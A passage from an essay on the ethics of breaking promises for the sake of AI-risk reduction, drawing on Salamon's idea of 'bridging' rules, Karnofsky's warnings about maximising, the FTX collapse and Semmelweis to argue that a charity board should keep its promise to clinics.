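Someone who cares only about the total benefit to poor people may think this is a good exchange. But if each child has a claim of her own, the later nets don't compensate the children who went without, and Harriet has lent something that wasn't hers to lend. She would do better to lend money whose purpose can wait. If part of her budget were for a new clinic roof, most of the patients who went without it in 2027 would still be there to benefit from it in 2032.

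### Rules for people who make mistakes

The loan also depends on trust. Harriet would be foolish to lend to an adviser who had just persuaded the board to break its promise to the clinics.

Salamon argues in *Ethical Design Patterns* (2025) that rules such as telling the truth and respecting property help people predict what others will do, and so work together on a large scale. For example, she can plan to buy tea and drink it because property rules keep her plans from conflicting with other people's. A postal service can deliver letters for decades if it has a clear purpose, promotes people fairly and rewards honest record-keeping. People who try to bring about a good result directly, for example by assassinating a politician or pressuring the public, often achieve something quite different. Salamon thinks efforts to reduce AI risk have backfired fairly often.

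Good rules sometimes conflict, and people then need an agreed way to respect both. Salamon calls such arrangements "bridging" rules. For example, a country may need to send soldiers into battle although it regards every life as precious, so people expect its leader to avoid wasting soldiers' lives, honour those who die and look after those who come home disabled. Friends who want to drink together and get home safely can choose one person to stay sober and drive.

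She thinks people lack good bridging rules for AI. She supports a rule that companies probably shouldn't build something that most experts think has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone. Many people hesitate to endorse this rule because they also believe that governments shouldn't control technology, in case this leads to tyranny.

Salamon accepts that it may sometimes be best to put survival first and ignore the other rules when they conflict with it, but she thinks this has large drawbacks. If AI safety campaigners stop worrying about tyranny, they make tyranny more likely than it has to be. People who hate tyranny will oppose them and may attack even their sound arguments. The campaigners may also work with less energy and judgement, because part of them still cares about what they have decided to ignore. People who want power for other reasons can use AI safety as an excuse, while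 the campaigners mistake them for allies.

The same problems would arise if the board broke its promise to the clinics in the name of survival. Health charities would begin to see AI safety as a threat to their budgets. The board's staff, many of whom joined to help the sick, would lose enthusiasm. A board member who had always wanted to stop funding the clinics could use the risk of extinction as an excuse to vote for breaking the promise.

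Rules also protect people from their own miscalculations. Suppose the board takes the $20 million it promised to the clinics and adds it to the fast grant. If its estimate of the grant's leverage is right, it saves an expected 8,720 lives instead of 4,000, a gain of 4,720. If the estimate is ten times too high, it saves only 872, a loss of 3,128. Breaking the promise therefore saves more lives on average than keeping it only if the estimate has at least a 40% chance of being right. If a hundred boards made this calculation and only thirty had sound estimates, more people would live if every board followed a rule of keeping its promises, even before counting the loss of trust from broken ones.

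Karnofsky (2022) gave a related warning. He thought that effective altruism was about maximising, and that maximising is dangerous when people are unsure what to maximise, because they may sacrifice important things they have left out. He was reassured that most effective altruists don't really live this way. Davidmanheim replied in *"Doing Good Best" isn't the EA ideal* (2022) that effective altruism doesn't require maximising, but that the community had gone too far towards it and was already suffering real damage.

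Later that year, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. A court afterwards convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruism, of fraud. Karnofsky became more worried and said he would write the reassuring part of his essay quite differently. In *How to reform effective altruism after SBF Vox interview*, he said that doing the most good possible is a good idea "in moderation", and that people who work about as hard as others and have plenty else in their lives can still do a huge amount of good.

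Someone who expects AI to change everything may reply that rules made for ordinary times can fail in new ones. One of Salamon's own examples supports this, because the usual rules about respecting senior colleagues led to deaths. In a Vienna hospital in the 1840s, about 7% of women were dying after childbirth. Ignaz Semmelweis had strong evidence that far fewer would die if doctors washed their hands in a chlorine solution, but most doctors ignored him and the hospital dismissed him. Salamon suspects this was partly because people had no decent way to face the possibility that respected doctors were killing their patients.

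A reader of her essay suggested that a similar rule holds back action on AI. Governments don't usually take drastic measures because of a purely theoretical argument about a new kind of threat. This has served them well, since many people have wrongly predicted the end of the world, but the rule would be fatal if such a prediction were right. Another reader replied that if physicists had calculated a 50% chance that the first atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, governments would surely have stopped the project. The first reader answered that those physicists had well-tested equations, and nobody has anything similar for superintelligence.

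People also tend to discover good rules by making mistakes. Another reader pointed out that countries acted against cigarettes, leaded petrol and drunk driving only after much visible harm. If the first serious AI accident could kill everyone, there may be no time to learn this way. This is a strong reason to create new rules for AI companies before an accident, even if some turn out to be too strict.

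It is a much weaker reason for the board to break its promise. Nurses still plan their lives around their contracts, and donors still expect a charity to tell them the truth, even though the technology may be new. Salamon doesn't treat ethics as a fixed list of rules, and she admires the campaigners who made it normal to take a drunk friend's car keys. They added a rule for a danger that earlier generations hadn't faced, without having to give up honesty or promise-keeping.
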